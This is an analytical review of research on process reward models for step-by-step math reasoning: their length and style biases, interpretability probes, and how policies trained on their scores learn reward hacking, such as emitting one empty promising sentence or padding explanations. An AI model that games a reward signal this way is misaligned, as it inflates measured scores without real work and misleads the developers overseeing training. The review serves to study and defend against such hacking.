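| Baker's chain | Right answer | Every step correct | Sound final argument |
|---|---|---|---|
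| Corrects 170 to 180, then gets 10 | accept | reject | accept |
| Gets 10 from two canceling mistakes | accept | reject | reject |

An ORM trained on final answers is optimized for the first target, and a standard PRM for the second. Someone who wants trustworthy reasoning from a model that revises its work probably wants the third, which neither kind of training label measures. Lee and colleagues' 15.3% combines genuine recoveries with lucky answers, so the PRMs' apparent failure is partly real and partly correct rejection. Splitting the 520 or so ProcessBench solutions into these two groups would show how large each part is.

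How to label the wrong step is less controversial, and Xie and colleagues discount any success that came from revising it. For recovery chains, the important choice is how to label the steps after the mistake. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) distinguishes steps that build on an error from steps at which the error stops affecting the reasoning, so a PRM can learn that a chain has recovered. It reports better results than PRMs trained on rollout labels, both for whole solutions and for single steps. However, the labels come from language models, so their quality is limited by how well those models can follow a long chain with several changes of direction.

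### How far the comparison extends

Lee and colleagues recommend a discriminative PRM for short chains with clean labels, and a generative ORM for long chains, frequent corrections or mixed subjects. This is reasonable advice for choosing final answers with models like theirs, which had at most 14 billion parameters. In the first version of the paper, they acknowledged that the results may not extend to open-ended writing. They dropped that caveat in the revised version, but still tested only on questions with checkable answers.

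To save computation, the researchers trained their models with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a network and leaves its original weights unchanged. Training all the weights might change the ranking. Doubling the size of the added matrices changed each PRM's best-of-16 accuracy by less than half a point, so the matrices' size probably didn't limit the PRMs. None of the reward models could use tools such as a calculator or a program to check a step.

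All four also learned from fixed examples rather than by reinforcement learning. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests the training method may matter. It rewarded verifiers only for their final verdict on a solution, yet they got better at finding the first wrong step. On a benchmark of agent tasks, accuracy at locating that step rose by 5.4 and 4.5 points for two Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering, and by 2.5 points for one that doesn't. The gains were smaller than in mathematics, perhaps because an agent can fail by leaving out an action, which leaves no wrong step to find.

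## Surface features that move a process reward model's score

A surface cue is a property of the text, such as length, layout or tone, that can vary independently of whether the reasoning is correct. For example, step 2 of the baker's chain could read "12 × 15 = 180" or "Multiplying the 12 trays by the 15 rolls on each, we find that the baker has made 180 rolls in total." Both state the same correct calculation. "12 × 15 = 170" looks almost the same as the first version but is wrong. A PRM that measures correctness should score the two correct versions alike and the wrong one much lower.

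Rewording a step can change a small policy's chance of finishing the problem, so a modest change in the score of a PRM trained on rollouts isn't necessarily a mistake.

Researchers have looked for surface cues by editing the text a PRM reads and by examining the network's internal activity. Editing the text gives more direct evidence.

### Removing or replacing the question

A PRM might score a solution on its internal consistency, regardless of whether it answers the question. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* by altering the input and measuring the absolute change in score. In some tests they removed the question, the first half of the steps, the last half, or everything except the final answer. In others they paired the solution with a different question or replaced the numbers in the original question with random ones.

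Removing the question changed a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM's scores the least, while removing all the steps changed them far more. Pairing a solution with the wrong question also changed the scores more than removing the question did, and random numbers changed them even more, especially on GSM8K. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a text is coherent and depend more on familiar reasoning patterns than on understanding the problem.

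They also measured how the alterations affected best-of-N selection with three PRMs and an ORM. The table gives average accuracy (%) over four mathematics benchmarks, recalculated from the results for each benchmark because two of the paper's averages are slightly off. The Skywork PRMs selected from 16 solutions generated by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the Llama reward models selected from eight generated by a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

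| Reward model | One solution | Full input | No question | Wrong question | First half of steps removed | Last half removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork PRM, 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 | 65.5 | 64.6 |
| Skywork PRM, 7B | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.5 | 66.4 | 65.5 |
| Llama PRM, 8B | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 | 30.8 | 29.7 |
| Llama ORM, 8B | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 | 32.2 | 32.6 |

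The Skywork PRMs improved on a single solution by only two or three points even with the full input, so we can't learn much from their results. In the Llama results, which are more informative, the PRM kept 76% of its gain over a single solution when the question was removed, and the ORM kept 71%. Removing the question hurt the ORM about as much as removing half of the solution, so the question mattered more than the paper's conclusion suggests.

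Keeping most of the gain also doesn't prove that the reward models take a shortcut, because a solution usually repeats most of the question. Anyone who reads the baker's chain can work out that there were 12 trays of 15 rolls and that she sold 100. They can also see that "12 × 15 = 170" is wrong. They need the question only for errors such as copying 12 as 13, which gives

13 × 15 = 195, 195 − 100 = 95, 95 ÷ 8 = 11.875, so 12 bags.

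If most wrong solutions contain an arithmetic or logical error that is visible in the solution itself, even a perfect checker would lose little accuracy if the question were removed.

The results with the wrong question suggest that the reward models use the question when they have it, since swapping in another question eliminated the Llama models' entire gain. A perfect checker would also gain nothing in this test. None of the candidates answers the new question, so it would reject them all and choose at random, which gives the accuracy of a single solution, 24.8%. Xu and colleagues point out that the ORM did worse than a single solution, but its result is close to that of a perfect checker.

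The same is true of the random numbers. If the number of trays in the question changes to 14, a chain that begins with 12 × 15 no longer solves it, and its score should drop. The absolute change in score doesn't distinguish this appropriate drop from an arbitrary one. It also makes sense for a score to change when half the argument is missing.

Xu and colleagues didn't test whether removing the question has less effect on solutions that restate it. A direct test would use solutions whose only error is a miscopied number. If a PRM scored the 13-tray chain as highly with the question as without it, it would be failing to check the solution against the problem. A PRM that rarely needed the question in mathematics could miss errors when transferred to law, where an argument may leave out many facts that the question supplies.

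### Longer versions of the same step

Length is easier to isolate, because researchers can lengthen a step without changing its content. In *CoLD*, Congmin Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) lengthened solution steps by duplicating text or having a language model rewrite them more verbosely. The same PRM consistently gave the longer versions higher scores than the originals. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Xiaohua Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) credits Zheng and colleagues with finding a strong length bias in PRMs.

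Duplication is the cleaner of the two edits because it adds no new reasoning. A verbose rewrite by a strong model can spell out a justification that the original only implied, and a human grader might also prefer it. The plotted comparison uses rewrites by DeepSeek-V3, so some of the score increase could come from clearer reasoning.

To correct the bias, Congmin Zheng and colleagues add a second network that estimates how much of a score comes from verbosity. If r is the PRM's score, s the second network's output (between 0 and 1) and ℓ the length of the step in tokens, the corrected score is

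(r − c) × s − αℓ,

where c and α are constants that set the strength of the correction. The second network receives its input with random noise added, to make it harder for it to pick up the meaning of the step. In the full version, both networks train together. One part of the loss pushes the correlation between r and length toward zero, and another pushes the second network's output to correlate with length as strongly as possible. A cross-entropy term keeps the combined score tied to the correctness labels. A simpler version leaves an existing PRM unchanged and trains only the second network.

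The next table shows best-of-16 results on solutions by Llama-3-70B-Instruct. GSM-Plus is a benchmark built to test how robustly models solve mathematics problems.

| PRM | Version of the correction | Accuracy on 500 MATH problems, % | Average length of the chosen MATH solutions | Accuracy on GSM-Plus, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues' base PRM | Full | 44.8 → 49.2 | 556 → 313 | 71.0 → 73.8 |
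| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Simpler | 45.0 → 49.0 | 595 → 331 | 73.9 → 74.4 |
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | Simpler | 49.0 → 50.6 | 547 → 282 | 73.5 → 73.8 |
| Math-Shepherd's PRM | Simpler | 46.4 → 47.2 | 459 → 332 | 72.3 → 72.5 |

The corrected PRMs chose much shorter solutions without losing accuracy, so the uncorrected PRMs' preference for longer ones wasn't helping. The accuracy gains vary more, from four to 22 problems on MATH in this table. When two weaker models generated the solutions, the full correction gained only 0.2 and 1.0 points.

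The gains could also arise because the policy writes longer solutions when its reasoning goes wrong. Its shorter solutions would then be correct more often, and any method that favors them would raise accuracy even if the original PRM had no bias. Subtracting a simple length penalty counts against this explanation, since it cut the average length from 556 to 495 but left accuracy on MATH unchanged at 44.8%. However, the penalty shortened the chosen solutions far less than the full correction did, so a fairer comparison would be to always choose the shortest solution or to increase the penalty until the lengths match.

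*LUCID* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for GPT-5-mini, a general language model used to rate steps. It approved steps of up to 200 characters 7 to 10 percentage points less often than it should have, and longer steps about 30 points less often. The shortfall was largest, at 43.9 points, for redundant steps near the end that restated earlier results, possibly because GPT-5-mini penalized the repetition.

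These figures compare different steps, so they don't isolate the effect of length. Long steps tend to come late in a chain, where GPT-5-mini was too strict anyway, and many of them are computations, which are harder to check. Congmin Zheng and colleagues avoided this problem by lengthening the same step. PRMs and prompted language models may still respond to length in opposite ways. If so, a correction developed for one would make the other worse.

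### Wrong steps that look right

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that both ordinary PRMs and generative verifiers often give high scores to steps that look plausible but are mathematically wrong. The paper attributes part of the problem to training data in which most steps are correct. Even a failed solution usually has several correct steps before its first error.

Bayes' rule shows how the imbalance raises scores. Suppose that 90% of training steps are correct, so the odds in favor of a step are 9 to 1. The PRM detects something slightly odd about a step, and this oddity is three times as common in wrong steps as in correct ones. The odds fall to 3 to 1, which is a score of

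3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.75.

That probability is right given what the PRM detected, but the step still passes the usual threshold of 0.5. Best-of-N is less affected, because a solution without the oddity would still score higher.

The same score becomes wrong when the data shifts. If half of the steps on a harder set of problems are incorrect, the odds that a step is correct start at 1 to 1, and the oddity should lower them to 1 to 3, a probability of 0.25. A PRM that learned the earlier proportions would still output 0.75. Other PRMs, such as the one Zhang and colleagues trained on their new rollout labels, are too strict on hard problems.

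### Choosing steps for reasoning models

Reasoning models, which think at length before they answer, write very differently from the models behind most PRM training data. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Dontsov, Korznikov et al., 2026) tested whether Qwen2.5-Math-PRM can guide them, using three reasoning models and four conventional mathematics models. At each step, the model being guided wrote five candidate continuations, each ending at a blank line, and the one the PRM scored highest was added to the chain. The table gives accuracy (%) without and with this guidance.

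| Policy | OlympiadBench | MATH, 500 problems | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Conventional* | | | |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30 → 36.4 | 66 → 68.8 | 24 → 25.1 |
| Mathstral-7B | 17 → 24.6 | 40 → 54.6 | 11 → 16.2 |
| NuminaMath-7B | 19 → 21.6 | 43 → 52.2 | 10 → 14.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 11 → 18.8 | 36 → 48.0 | 11 → 19.5 |
| *Reasoning* | | | |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 24 → 41.5 | 54 → 49.4 | 15 → 14.0 |
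| Qwen3-8B | 51 → 48.4 | 74 → 72.8 | 34 → 29.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47 → 46.1 | 72 → 70.0 | 15 → 14.3 |

Guidance helped the conventional models in all 12 comparisons. It lowered the reasoning models' accuracy in eight of nine comparisons, by 0.7 to 4.6 points. The exception is the DeepSeek model on OlympiadBench, which gained 17.5 points to reach 41.5%. This gain contradicts the paper's claim that the PRM consistently fails to help reasoning models. It may be a reporting error, because 41.5% is also well above the 32% of problems the model solved at least once in four unguided attempts.

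Several of the declines are small enough to be noise, since an accuracy near 50% on 500 problems has a standard error of 2.2 points. The lack of any gain across those eight comparisons is better supported than the harm. Qwen3-8B didn't gain on MATH because it had little room to improve, with four attempts solving only one percentage point more of the problems than a single attempt did. Limited room doesn't explain the DeepSeek model's result on MATH, because four attempts raised its accuracy from 54% to 65%.

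DeepSeekMath-7B also went through reinforcement learning but doesn't write out long deliberations, and it benefited from the PRM. Dontsov and colleagues therefore suspect that the thinking text causes the problem. Zeng and colleagues found a slight gain with VersaPRM on DeepSeek-R1's law solutions, but they used weighted voting over finished solutions, which tolerates scoring errors much better than letting a PRM choose every step.

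Reasoning models often make mistakes and then correct them in their thinking text, so a PRM that penalizes every mistake would steer them away from tentative steps even if formatting did not affect its scores.

### How predictable the score is from early layers

Dontsov and colleagues looked for the cause inside the PRM. They began by training linear probes, which are simple regressions, to predict the PRM's score from its activations (the numbers it computes at each layer). For each policy, they took 12,000 steps, trained a probe on each layer's activations, and measured its explained variance (R²) on held-out steps.

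For conventional solutions, R² was near zero in the early layers and rose mainly in the second half of the network, whereas it already exceeded 0.6 at the second layer for text by reasoning models. Early layers have done little processing beyond individual words and symbols, so Dontsov and colleagues infer that the PRM judges reasoning models' text by superficial patterns.

A high R² can also arise when the PRM judges the mathematics properly. Suppose half of a reasoning model's steps are remarks such as "Wait, let me check that again", which always score 0.9. The other half are calculations, whose scores average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2 that depends entirely on whether they are right. The difference between the two kinds of step contributes a variance of 0.2² = 0.04, and the differences among calculations contribute half of 0.2², or 0.02. A probe that only tells remarks from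 calculations would reach

0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.02) = 0.67.

It would do so without predicting anything about which calculations are right. Measuring R² on calculations alone would show whether early layers also predict those scores.

### What the 80% figure counts

Dontsov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the PRM's activations to find out which patterns it had picked up. The individual numbers in an activation vector rarely have a clear meaning, so a sparse autoencoder rewrites the vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction is a feature, and its coefficient in the sum is the feature's activation. For example, the activation vector for "12 × 15 = 180" might be roughly 2.0 times a multiplication feature plus 0.5 times a feature for spaces around symbols.

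If h is the original vector and z the list of feature activations, an encoder computes z from h and a decoder computes an approximation ĥ from z. A standard training loss is

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|.

The first term encourages accurate reconstruction and the second keeps most features at zero. Dontsov and colleagues instead enforced sparsity directly by keeping only the largest activations, about 60 per token out of 32,768 features. They trained one autoencoder for each of the PRM's 28 layers, using 800 million tokens of text generated by a Qwen mathematics model and DeepSeek-R1.

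For the analysis they used layer 15, where the autoencoder accounted for 73% of the variance in the activations. They compared text by reasoning models with text by conventional models in 108 pairings of models and benchmarks. Each feature got a preference score,

a(reasoning) ÷ [a(reasoning) + a(conventional)],

where a is its average activation per token. A score above 0.7 means that the feature was at least 2.3 times as active on the reasoning models' text. Features had to exceed 0.7 in at least 80% of 72 pairings, and then pass a statistical test on the other 36. Fifty features qualified.

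Dontsov and colleagues inspected the text that activated these 50 features and labeled each feature by hand. Ten responded to mathematical expressions, terms or the structure of a mathematical argument. The other 40, which are the paper's 80%, responded to whitespace, punctuation, special characters and similar details. All 50 together make up about 0.15% of the features at one layer. The statistical test confirmed that the features prefer reasoning models' text, but it didn't test whether the labels were right.

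The selection also favors formatting features, because it picks features that are more active on reasoning models' text, which is laid out differently from conventional solutions. Any network that can read both styles probably has such features. Even a perfect PRM has to recognize a line break or an unusual multiplication sign before it can ignore it. Dontsov and colleagues report no corresponding share for random features or for features more active on conventional solutions, so it's hard to tell whether 80% is unusually high.

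More importantly, they didn't alter any of the 40 features to see whether the PRM's score would change. They call the result direct evidence that the PRM relies on style, but the evidence only establishes that the PRM represents style. In a simple case, suppose the score is

0.1 + 0.8 × (correctness feature) + 0 × (layout feature).

The layout feature could be active on every step a reasoning model writes and still have no effect on the score. If reasoning models also made fewer errors, the feature would correlate with high scores anyway. Setting it to zero and running the rest of the network would reveal the lack of effect, because the score would not change.

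### Changing features to see whether the score changes

In *Causal Reward Adjustment*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) altered features. They use "reward hacking" to mean any wrong step that gets a high score, even if no policy was trained to exploit the PRM. In their main example, the PRM gives 0.973 to a step that requires 5 ≤ x ≤ −5, which is impossible.

One study trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of Math-Shepherd's PRM and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, using about 190,000 steps from GSM8K and MATH solutions. It then divided a sample of steps into wrong steps that received high scores and all other steps. It counted a feature as suspect if the feature's average activation differed between the two groups by more than four standard errors.

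To correct a step's score, their method replaces the suspect feature's activation with several typical values, runs the rest of the PRM for each one and averages the resulting scores by how common each value is:

corrected score = Σ (score with the feature set to z) × (share of steps with value z).

Suppose a feature has a value of 0 in 80% of steps and 2 in the other 20%. A wrong step with the feature at 2 scores 0.85, but would score 0.75 with the feature at 0. Its corrected score is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.77. A step with the same content but without the feature would also get 0.77, so having the feature no longer raises the score.

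Altering the suspect features lowered the scores of the wrong, high-scoring steps by about 0.04 on average and hardly affected other steps. Altering random features had almost no effect on either group. Both procedures replaced the PRM's activations with the autoencoder's approximation, so reconstruction errors alone can't explain the difference. This is stronger evidence than Dontsov and colleagues offer, because it shows the PRM's score depends on the selected features.

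The comparison with random features would be more convincing if those features were about as active as the suspect ones. A feature that is almost always zero will usually be set to zero or close to it, which changes nothing. A drop of 0.04 is also small, since it would lower the impossible inequality's score from 0.973 to about 0.93.

Even so, the corrected scores improved beam search, which repeatedly keeps the four unfinished solutions with the highest scores. Across three policies and two PRMs, average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K. Accuracy improved in all 12 combinations of policy, PRM and benchmark, by 0.3 to 3.6 points. Small changes in score can matter here because they can change which of several similar candidates the search keeps.

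It is less clear that the altered features are surface cues. Song and colleagues assume that features that distinguish the two groups represent style, step length or stock phrases. But the comparison group contains mostly sound steps, so a feature could also distinguish the groups by responding to the mathematics of the errors, such as a type of inequality that policies often get wrong. Lowering scores through such a feature would improve accuracy without removing any stylistic bias. Comparing wrong steps that score high with wrong steps that score low would better isolate the features that mislead the PRM.

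Two further examples of reward hacking in the 2025 preprint by Song and colleagues also raise doubts about the labels, because the displayed solutions are correct. In one, the roots of 8x³ + 4ax² + 2bx + a have a product of 32. That product equals −a/8, so a = −256, which is the displayed answer, but the accompanying text describes a nonexistent sign error. In the other, the text criticizes a claim about perpendicular lines that doesn't appear in the solution. If the labels used to select features contain similar mistakes, some of those features may have little to do with wrong steps. The preprint's estimate that reward hacking occurs in 49.5% of errors is uncertain for the same reason.

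The preprint's autoencoder is also far less sparse than the ones Dontsov and colleagues trained, with about 3,600 features active at once compared with about 60. Each feature is therefore less likely to have a single clear meaning, and altering one may change several things about how the PRM represents the step.

Editing a feature may also produce activations that don't correspond to anything a policy would write. Congmin Zheng and colleagues' longer steps, by contrast, are real inputs, so their effect on the score doesn't depend on an interpretation of the network. An equivalent test for reasoning models would rewrite their steps in the layout of conventional solutions while keeping every idea, false start and correction. If the PRM then chose better steps, formatting would be a likely cause of its failure. Otherwise, the cause would more likely be how it judges exploration and self-correction.

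## What happens when a model is trained to maximize these scores

A PRM can score ordinary solutions well even if it badly overrates one solution in a thousand. But when a policy is trained to maximize the PRM's scores, each update makes high-scoring text more common, including text that scores highly by mistake. The policy therefore causes its own distribution shift toward whatever the PRM overrates. Reward hacking occurs when the measured reward rises without any improvement in what it is supposed to measure. Several PRMs have failed this way, some within 50 training steps. Training on PRM scores has also raised accuracy, usually before hacking began or when a program checked some of the final answers.

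### How training makes a rare error common

The table shows four kinds of response to the baker's problem. The scores and starting shares are invented. Suppose training maximizes the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which is the objective Xiaohua Wang and colleagues give for standard reinforcement learning from human feedback. The best policy then gives each response a share proportional to

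starting share × e^(t × score),

where t is 1 divided by the weight of the penalty. A larger t means stronger optimization.

| Response | PRM score | Share at the start | Share at t = 20 | Share at t = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound chain, answer 10 | 0.85 | 50% | 97.2% | 17.0% |
| 12 × 15 = 170, never corrected | 0.40 | 40% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Drops the ⅔ tray, answer 12 | 0.60 | 9.9% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
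| One sentence promising to solve the problem | 0.98 | 0.1% | 2.6% | 83.0% |
| *Average PRM score* | | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

Eight ordinary samples include the overrated sentence less than 1% of the time, and best-of-8 gives the right answer in almost 99% of cases, so this PRM would do well on a best-of-N benchmark. Moderate training raises accuracy from 50% to 97%. But stronger optimization lowers accuracy to 17% while the average score keeps rising, so a developer who saw only the score would have no reason to stop training.

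Starting out rare doesn't delay a hack much. *SimHack* (2026) defines the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled responses show it. In the invented example, the empty sentence reaches half at t ≈ 48. If it started out ten times rarer, it would reach half at t ≈ 66, because its share grows exponentially.

Best-of-N selection applies the same pressure more weakly, because it can only choose among responses the policy already writes, while training can make a one-in-a-thousand response the usual one. Even under this weaker pressure, Hanning Zhang and colleagues' PRMs stopped improving results with more samples from a stronger policy.

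### How two PRMs react to edited solutions

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested PRMs on edited solutions and as training rewards. For the first test, they had GPT-4o edit ProcessBench solutions in eight ways. Four edits changed only the wording or the order within a step, and the other four damaged the logic or the match between question and solution. GPT-4o also checked that the edits had the intended effect, and the researchers manually reviewed the cases with the largest score changes.

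The table gives the average change in a solution's score, which is the lowest step score for the Qwen PRM and the last step score for the Skywork PRM.

| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork PRM, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Longer wording | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Shorter wording | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
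| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added to a step | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Changes in wording hardly affected the scores. Congmin Zheng and colleagues, however, found that PRMs gave higher scores to longer versions of the same step. The results may differ because Zheng and colleagues' edits included outright duplication.

The Qwen PRM's score usually fell sharply when a solution contained a false assumption, though many such solutions kept a high score. The Skywork PRM's score fell much less. Some of that difference may be appropriate, because the Skywork PRM estimates the chance of reaching the right answer. In one of the paper's examples, the edit adds an assumption that two numbers are greater than 20 and a claim that the calculation proceeds accordingly. If the later steps don't use that assumption, the edit makes the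 step wrong without making the right answer much less likely.

The paper's text and summary table conflict on how the PRMs score solutions paired with unrelated questions. According to the text, the Skywork PRM reliably penalizes the mismatch, with most changes near −0.8, and the Qwen PRM largely misses it. In the table, the Qwen PRM has the larger average drop. Skywork's average change there is −0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so at most about 15% of solutions could have lost 0.8 or more. It is therefore unclear which PRM better detects that a solution answers a different question.

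The Qwen PRM's score fell by an average of 0.85 when only the numbers in the question changed, so Tiwari and colleagues' conclusion that PRMs detect fluency instead of verifying reasoning is too strong for that model. In a separate test, directly optimizing additions to wrong solutions raised the scores of a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM above 0.9 but had little success against the two larger PRMs.

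### Training a small policy on competition problems

Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME 2024 problems, with PRM scores as the only reward. The two runs failed in different ways.

With the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 3–4%, or about one of the 30 problems. The policy learned to write elaborate solutions that were wrong. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with the same sentence introducing a step-by-step solution, then stopped without giving one.

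The Qwen PRM scored that sentence correctly in a narrow sense, since the sentence contains no error. The problem is using the lowest step score as the whole reward, because a response that makes no claims has no step that could score badly. This PRM was among the best at finding errors on ProcessBench, where every response is a real attempt at a solution.

### How much of the reward came from style

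To find out what the Skywork-trained policy had learned, Tiwari and colleagues had it solve problems from AIME 2025, which it hadn't trained on. They then reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics. The original policy's solutions averaged 0.246, the trained policy's 0.641, and the reworded ones 0.472. The share of the gain that disappeared was

(0.641 − 0.472) ÷ (0.641 − 0.246) = 0.169 ÷ 0.395 = 43%.

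Tiwari and colleagues attribute this 43% to style. The other 57% isn't necessarily better reasoning, since rewording could leave extra steps or unnecessary notation in place. The 43% is uncertain because the comparison doesn't include reworded solutions by the original policy. If rewording lowered any solution's score by 0.05, the share due to style learned in training would be 0.119 ÷ 0.395 = 30%.

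It may seem odd that rewording cost 0.169 here when it had changed the Skywork PRM's scores by only 0.02 on average in the first test. One reason may be size, since the first test used the 7-billion-parameter version. But the two results could both hold for a single PRM. Suppose that a solution involves 20 small choices of wording, each of which raises or lowers the score by 0.0085. In ordinary text the choices are random, so rewording changes the score by zero on average, with a standard deviation of

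0.0085 × √(2 × 20) ≈ 0.05.

Suppose 20 independent wording choices each raise or lower a PRM's score by 0.0085. Random combinations of these choices would produce the standard deviation that Tiwari and colleagues report for the larger Skywork PRM. A policy that learned the favorable option for all 20 choices would gain 20 × 0.0085 = 0.17, and rewording its solutions would on average remove the whole gain. A test on ordinary text can therefore show that a PRM has no general preference for a style and still miss the combinations that a policy will learn in training. For the same reason, the score changes of about 0.04 that Song and colleagues produced by altering a PRM's internal features could affect training more than their size suggests.

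These runs show that training can exploit both PRMs, but not how much accuracy a capable policy would lose by training on them. A small general model solves almost no AIME problems, so it rarely writes a sound solution that the PRM could reinforce. If the sound chain in the invented table started at 1% instead of 50%, the empty sentence would overtake it at t ≈ 18 instead of t ≈ 48. Accuracy might have stayed near zero even with a perfect reward, because GRPO gets no learning signal from a group of solutions that all fail. Tiwari and colleagues don't report a run rewarded by checking answers, which would have separated the effect of the PRMs' faults from that of the problems' difficulty.

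### Which errors a policy exploits

Experiments in mathematics can't measure exactly how far a process score has drifted from the true soundness of the steps, because checking the final answer reveals little about whether the steps were sound. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* by choosing a task where a program can evaluate every reason a model gives.

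The policy model has to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and the destination of the data, so there are 124,416 possible requests. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values determines the decision regardless of the other features, and minimal if no smaller subset of it is sufficient. The program finds every minimal sufficient set by searching through the possibilities.

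Suppose that a rule blocks any request that sends secret data outside the company, and that these two features are the only minimal sufficient set for a certain request. An explanation that cites exactly those two has a precision and a recall of 1. One that cites all ten features still has a recall of 1, but its precision is 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2. The true score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, minus penalties for excess length or a wrong decision, so the padded explanation gets at most

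2 × 0.2 × 1 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 0.33.

A verifier that checks only whether the cited features are sufficient would give both explanations full marks.

Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy for 150 steps against each of several flawed verifiers and used the exact program to score every response during training. Before training, the policy's true score on new rule sets was 0.731. Where the table has two figures, they come from two runs.

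| Verifier used for training | Effect of its flaw | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact program | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only sufficiency | Overrates padded explanations | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only recall | Overrates padded explanations | 0.692 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | Underrates good explanations | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | Underrates good explanations | 0.678, 0.648 |
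| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | Underrates good explanations | 0.641 |
| Lacks one of the access rules | Wrong scores, mostly right order | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Checks only the decision | Nearly every response gets full marks | 0.714 |

Policies exploited the two overrating verifiers by padding. In the first sufficiency run, the verifier's average score on the new rule sets was 0.940, while the true score was 0.667, and the average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 during training. Random misreadings didn't produce this growth. Arunkumar and colleagues explain that a verifier that overrates something rewards the policy for doing more of it, while one that underrates good work mostly wastes the training signal.

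The claim that underrating only weakens learning needs a qualification, because the policies trained with 15% and 30% misreadings also ended below their starting score. The 30% run ended about as low as the sufficiency runs. The claim concerns how much damage a given amount of misranking does. If s is the chance that a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, and u is the share of training steps on which responses to the same request got different rewards, then the loss in true score compared with exact training was roughly

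1.81 × s × u for overrating verifiers and 0.77 × s × u for underrating ones.

For example, with s = 0.2 and u = 0.6, the loss would be 0.22 or 0.09. Overrating is also harder for a developer to notice. A verifier that misreads features gives falling or mediocre scores, which suggest a problem, while the sufficiency verifier gives near-perfect ones.

The two coefficients come from one set of runs with a 4-billion-parameter model. In a second set, built with different software, they were 0.565 and 0.175. The loss from the sufficiency verifier was positive in all ten repeat runs but smaller, between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original set. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations for the smaller losses and couldn't account for them. The direction of the effect is therefore better supported than its size. Nobody has tested the effect on policies above 4 billion parameters,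 and all but one of the flawed verifiers were programs with deliberate defects, not PRMs trained on step labels.

A repeat run with another model, Phi-3.5-mini, is relevant to Tiwari and colleagues' small policy. The sufficiency verifier caused a loss of only 0.017 when the policy's starting score was 0.672, but a loss of 0.087 when longer preliminary training raised the starting score to 0.764. A policy may need some skill before it can exploit a given flaw, so a PRM that survives training with a weak policy could still fail with a strong one.

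If the asymmetry holds for PRMs, developers should prefer a strict PRM to a lenient one as a training reward. But a PRM that is strict on ordinary solutions can still be exploited. The Qwen PRM penalized most of the errors that Tiwari and colleagues inserted, yet the policy still learned to produce a response that the PRM overrated.

### Scoring a chain by its worst step

The rule for combining step scores into a training signal affects how easily a policy can exploit them. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) attribute much of this reward hacking to the usual practice in reinforcement learning of crediting a step with the sum of its own reward and all later ones. Their method, PURE, credits it with the minimum of those rewards instead.

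Suppose a PRM gives positive scores to good steps and negative scores to bad ones, and the policy writes two steps of planning before it gets the baker's product wrong. The scores in this table are invented:

| Step | PRM score | Credit under the sum | Credit under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists what to calculate | +0.8 | +0.8 | −0.6 |
| Says that division comes last | +0.8 | 0.0 | −0.6 |
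| 12 × 15 = 170 | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Continues with 70 rolls | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

When the reward is the sum of the step scores, training makes the first planning step more likely and the calculation less likely, even though the solution failed. A policy can raise its reward by continuing to plan and never calculating, which is one of the hacks Cheng and colleagues observed. Using the minimum instead gives no step positive credit. It also removes the reward for length, since 20 harmless steps scored 0.5 each add up to 10 but have a minimum of 0.5. Steps after the worst one get no credit because they can't change the minimum.

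PURE implements this by multiplying each step's score r by a weight,

e^(−r/T) ÷ Σ e^(−r/T),

where the sum runs over all steps in the chain, and then adding up the results as usual. With T = 0.1, the setting Cheng and colleagues used, the wrong product gets 98% of the total weight.

They tested both rules with a PRM they had trained on PRM800K's human labels. They used it to train three Qwen models, of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on about 8,000 of the harder problems in MATH. With the sum, training of the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 its average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% to around 30%. With the minimum, accuracy rose to 49.3%, but reward hacking still began at step 270, when the PRM's scores rose and the share of right answers dropped sharply.

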